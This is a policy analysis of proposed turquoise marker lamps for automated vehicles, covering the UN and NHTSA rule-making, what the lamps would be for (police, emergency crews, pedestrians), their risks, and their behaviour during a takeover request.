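### Finish the rule or reconsider the colour?

Japan had wanted the lamp rule ready by mid-2026, together with the new UN regulation on automated driving systems. At GRE's October session, Japan again asked the group not to delay. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission and the Netherlands expressed reservations about turquoise and suggested consulting WP.1, the UN forum on road traffic safety. The chair asked the task force to continue and prepare an official document for the next session. GRE usually meets in April and October, so a decision is unlikely before spring 2027.

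Consulting WP.1 is reasonable because it is responsible for the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The task force had raised a possible conflict with that treaty in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR*. WP.1 is also open to the general idea. Smith quotes its recommendation that Level 4 and 5 systems give other road users "sufficient information about their status".

However, SAE, NHTSA and the Chinese draft already use blue-green, so if Europe chose a different colour, travellers would have to learn two signals with the same meaning. Japan's impatience about the colour therefore seems justified, unless WP.1 finds a real legal obstacle. Its impatience about brightness and side lamps is less justified, because these determine whether people can see the signal.

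According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps*, the chair wants a car to keep its lamps off in any country that prohibits them. A car could then have to switch off its lamps at a border while still driving itself. In 2022, OICA objected to leaving the choice to individual countries.

### What the lamp would be for

#### Police

A police officer who sees a driver on a motorway looking at a phone can't tell from outside whether the car is at Level 2, where the driver should be watching the road, or at Level 3, where looking at a phone may be legal. A lamp would show the difference without a traffic stop, which no change in how the car moves could do. Helping police in this way is the most convincing purpose for a lamp, but it depends on Level 3 cars, which are rare and becoming rarer, and doesn't apply to robotaxis with an empty driver's seat.

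The officer also has to be able to trust the lamp. In a shopping mall in China, Smith found cars from more than one manufacturer that had turquoise exterior lamps but only Level 2 systems. Smith warns that the signal becomes useless to police if a car with its lamp lit may still need an attentive driver.

An invented example shows how quickly that could happen. Suppose that out of 100,000 cars, 100 are driving at Level 3 with their lamps on, and another 200 have turquoise lamps for decoration. A driver who looks only at the lamp would then be misled two times in three, because 200 of the 300 lit cars have a human driver. Police would be misled less often, because they mainly care about people on phones. If half of the Level 3 users and one in 20 of the drivers with decorative lamps are holding a phone, the lit cars contain 50 legal phone users and 10 offenders. The lamp would therefore mislead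 an officer who sees both a phone and a lamp one time in six.

Banning turquoise lights on cars without an active automated system would therefore be worthwhile even in countries that never require the lamp. A ban wouldn't stop someone from buying a turquoise LED strip, so for a serious offence, police would still need the car's record of whether the person or the system was driving.

#### Emergency crews

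NHTSA also expects the lamps to help emergency crews, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Firefighters who see a lit lamp know that waving at the person in the front seat may have no effect and that the car might move off by itself. But they can already recognise most robotaxis by their roof sensors and company markings. During the San Francisco power cut, the difficulty was reaching someone who could move the cars, which a lamp would not have made easier.

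The lamp would be more useful on a privately owned Level 4 car that looks like any other, particularly after a crash. To help in that situation, it should stay on while the car is stationary if the system could still drive away. The same rule would help a cyclist passing a robotaxi stopped at the kerb. These cases are a good argument for keeping the lamp on in at least some stationary vehicles, although a lamp that stayed on all night in a car park would mean very little.

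#### Public acceptance

NHTSA cites an international survey in which more than 80 per cent of drivers wanted a marker lamp to identify automated vehicles. *ADS Marker Lamps* reports high interest and positive feedback in Mercedes-Benz's own customer studies. People who want to know whether a vehicle is driving itself have a fair claim to be told, especially when they never agreed to share the road with the technology. But the surveys measure only what people want, and respondents did not have to give anything up to say yes.

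Showing that a vehicle is driving itself could also make people less accepting of automation. When an unmarked car hesitates at a junction, people behind it blame the driver, but they would blame automation, perhaps rightly, if a lamp showed that the car was driving itself.

#### Pedestrians

The German motoring club ADAC (2025) supports marker lamps because a person in the driver's seat may no longer have any influence on the car. For example, a passenger in a Level 4 car might smile and wave a pedestrian across. The gesture looks like a driver's promise to wait, but the car may still start moving. A lamp would show the pedestrian that the car is driving itself, so they would know to disregard the wave. ADAC wants lamps visible from all sides and far enough from the other signals not to obscure them.

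This argument applies more to towns than to motorways. UN rules restrict Level 3 lane-keeping systems to roads that ban pedestrians, so pedestrians would hardly ever see the lamps on these cars. A pedestrian who has correctly ignored the wave still needs to see the car braking before stepping out.

### What could go wrong

Marking a car as self-driving could lead people to exploit or attack it. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that Maxim Vovenko, who commented on NHTSA's proposal, expects drivers to cut in front of marked cars, force them to yield or brake sharply in front of them. Pedestrians might similarly step out because they know the car will stop. An industry position paper from the UN lighting group's files, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48*, also lists violence, cargo robbery, fake signals and risks to children as concerns. The paper points out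 that nobody has shown that marking has a net safety benefit on real roads, and that industry does not seek a mandate.

How much a lamp adds to these dangers depends on the vehicle. The crowds that have attacked Waymos could recognise them without one. But at night, thieves could see a turquoise light on a driverless lorry from a distance and infer that the cab may be empty. A lamp would also make a private car easier to target if it otherwise looks like an ordinary one. Mercedes-Benz studied other drivers' reactions in California between 2023 and 2025, but it used only five cars, far too few to measure rare aggression.

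Other people may trust a car too much when its lamp shows that it is driving itself. The lamp would stay on even if the system was driving badly or had failed to detect someone. According to SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*, Mercedes-Benz considers the lamps useful provided that the public learns their meaning first. People would also have to learn that a lit lamp doesn't mean the car is driving well or has detected them, which is harder to teach.

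The lamp would keep some of its meaning once most cars had it, although critics also worry that it would become meaningless. If 95 of every 100 cars were driving themselves, a pedestrian might sensibly take more care around the few cars without a lit lamp, because their drivers could be tired or distracted. Police would still be able to tell who had to watch the road. But the absence of a lit lamp is informative only if every automated car has to carry one. NHTSA's proposal would make the lamp optional, so a car without one might have a human driver, or it might be an automated car from a company that decided not to pay for lamps.

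### Does a label change what people do?

Japan has supplied much of the research behind the UN draft. In October 2024 its expert reported two experiments on how people perceive marker lamps in two layouts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* (2024). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) records that a survey of drivers in Japan, the United States, Britain and Germany followed in April 2025, after which GRE's chair encouraged the task force to draft a separate regulation. The experiments can help regulators choose a layout and the survey can show demand, but neither shows whether drivers leave a bigger gap behind a car with its marker lamps lit or whether pedestrians wait longer.

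In the Korean project, the share of people who trusted automated vehicles rose from 24.0 to 41.5 per cent, though most still didn't trust them afterwards. The share who considered them safe rose from 21.6 to 37.3 per cent, and people decided 3.64 seconds sooner whether to cross. But the project tested projections and text, including messages that the car was giving way, so these gains can't be credited to a lamp that doesn't show what the car is about to do.

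The hidden-driver studies described earlier are closer to the question because they show what people do without a label. Few people in the German study realised that the car was automated, and a lamp could change that. A lamp would probably also affect behaviour, since telling participants about automated vehicles tended to do so. It is harder to predict whether people would become more or less cautious, because the self-driving label in the video-clip experiment made people stress the pedestrian's duty to be careful, whereas the yellow signal in virtual reality led people to walk straight out.

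Those two results are compatible because only the yellow signal indicated that the car would stop. They suggest that a marker lamp might make people a little more careful at first. If the cars stopped every time, pedestrians could come to treat the lamp as permission to cross, even though its official meaning had not changed.

### What should the lamp show during a takeover request?

The American and UN texts seem to differ slightly on when the lamps should go out. In NHTSA's proposal, they go out when a person has to watch the road again, which could mean the moment of the takeover request. The UN chair's wording keeps them on while the system performs the dynamic driving task. A Level 3 car keeps driving until the user takes over, so if the lamps went out at the request, other drivers would assume that a person was in control while the user was still looking up from a film. A police officer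 might also stop the user for holding a phone that they were about to put down.

The UN wording is better here. The lamps should stay on until the person is driving, and throughout any minimal risk manoeuvre. They would then show who is driving at each moment, even where the law has already made the user responsible for failing to respond.

A pulsing lamp could warn following drivers early that the car may soon slow down. The task force asked GRE in April whether to allow pulsing, but NTSEL wants a steady light that changes only to dim at night. With the illustrative takeover times used earlier, an ordinary takeover would follow the pulsing more than 99 times in 100, so drivers would soon stop paying attention to it. Hazard lights already come on when the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre, and drivers know what they mean.

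In October, some governments proposed a gradual handover, which would make it harder to define when the lamp should switch off. If the system can still correct the steering or take back control, the user is not yet driving alone. The lamp should go out only when the system can no longer do either, and the car should notify the user at the same moment that they are driving.
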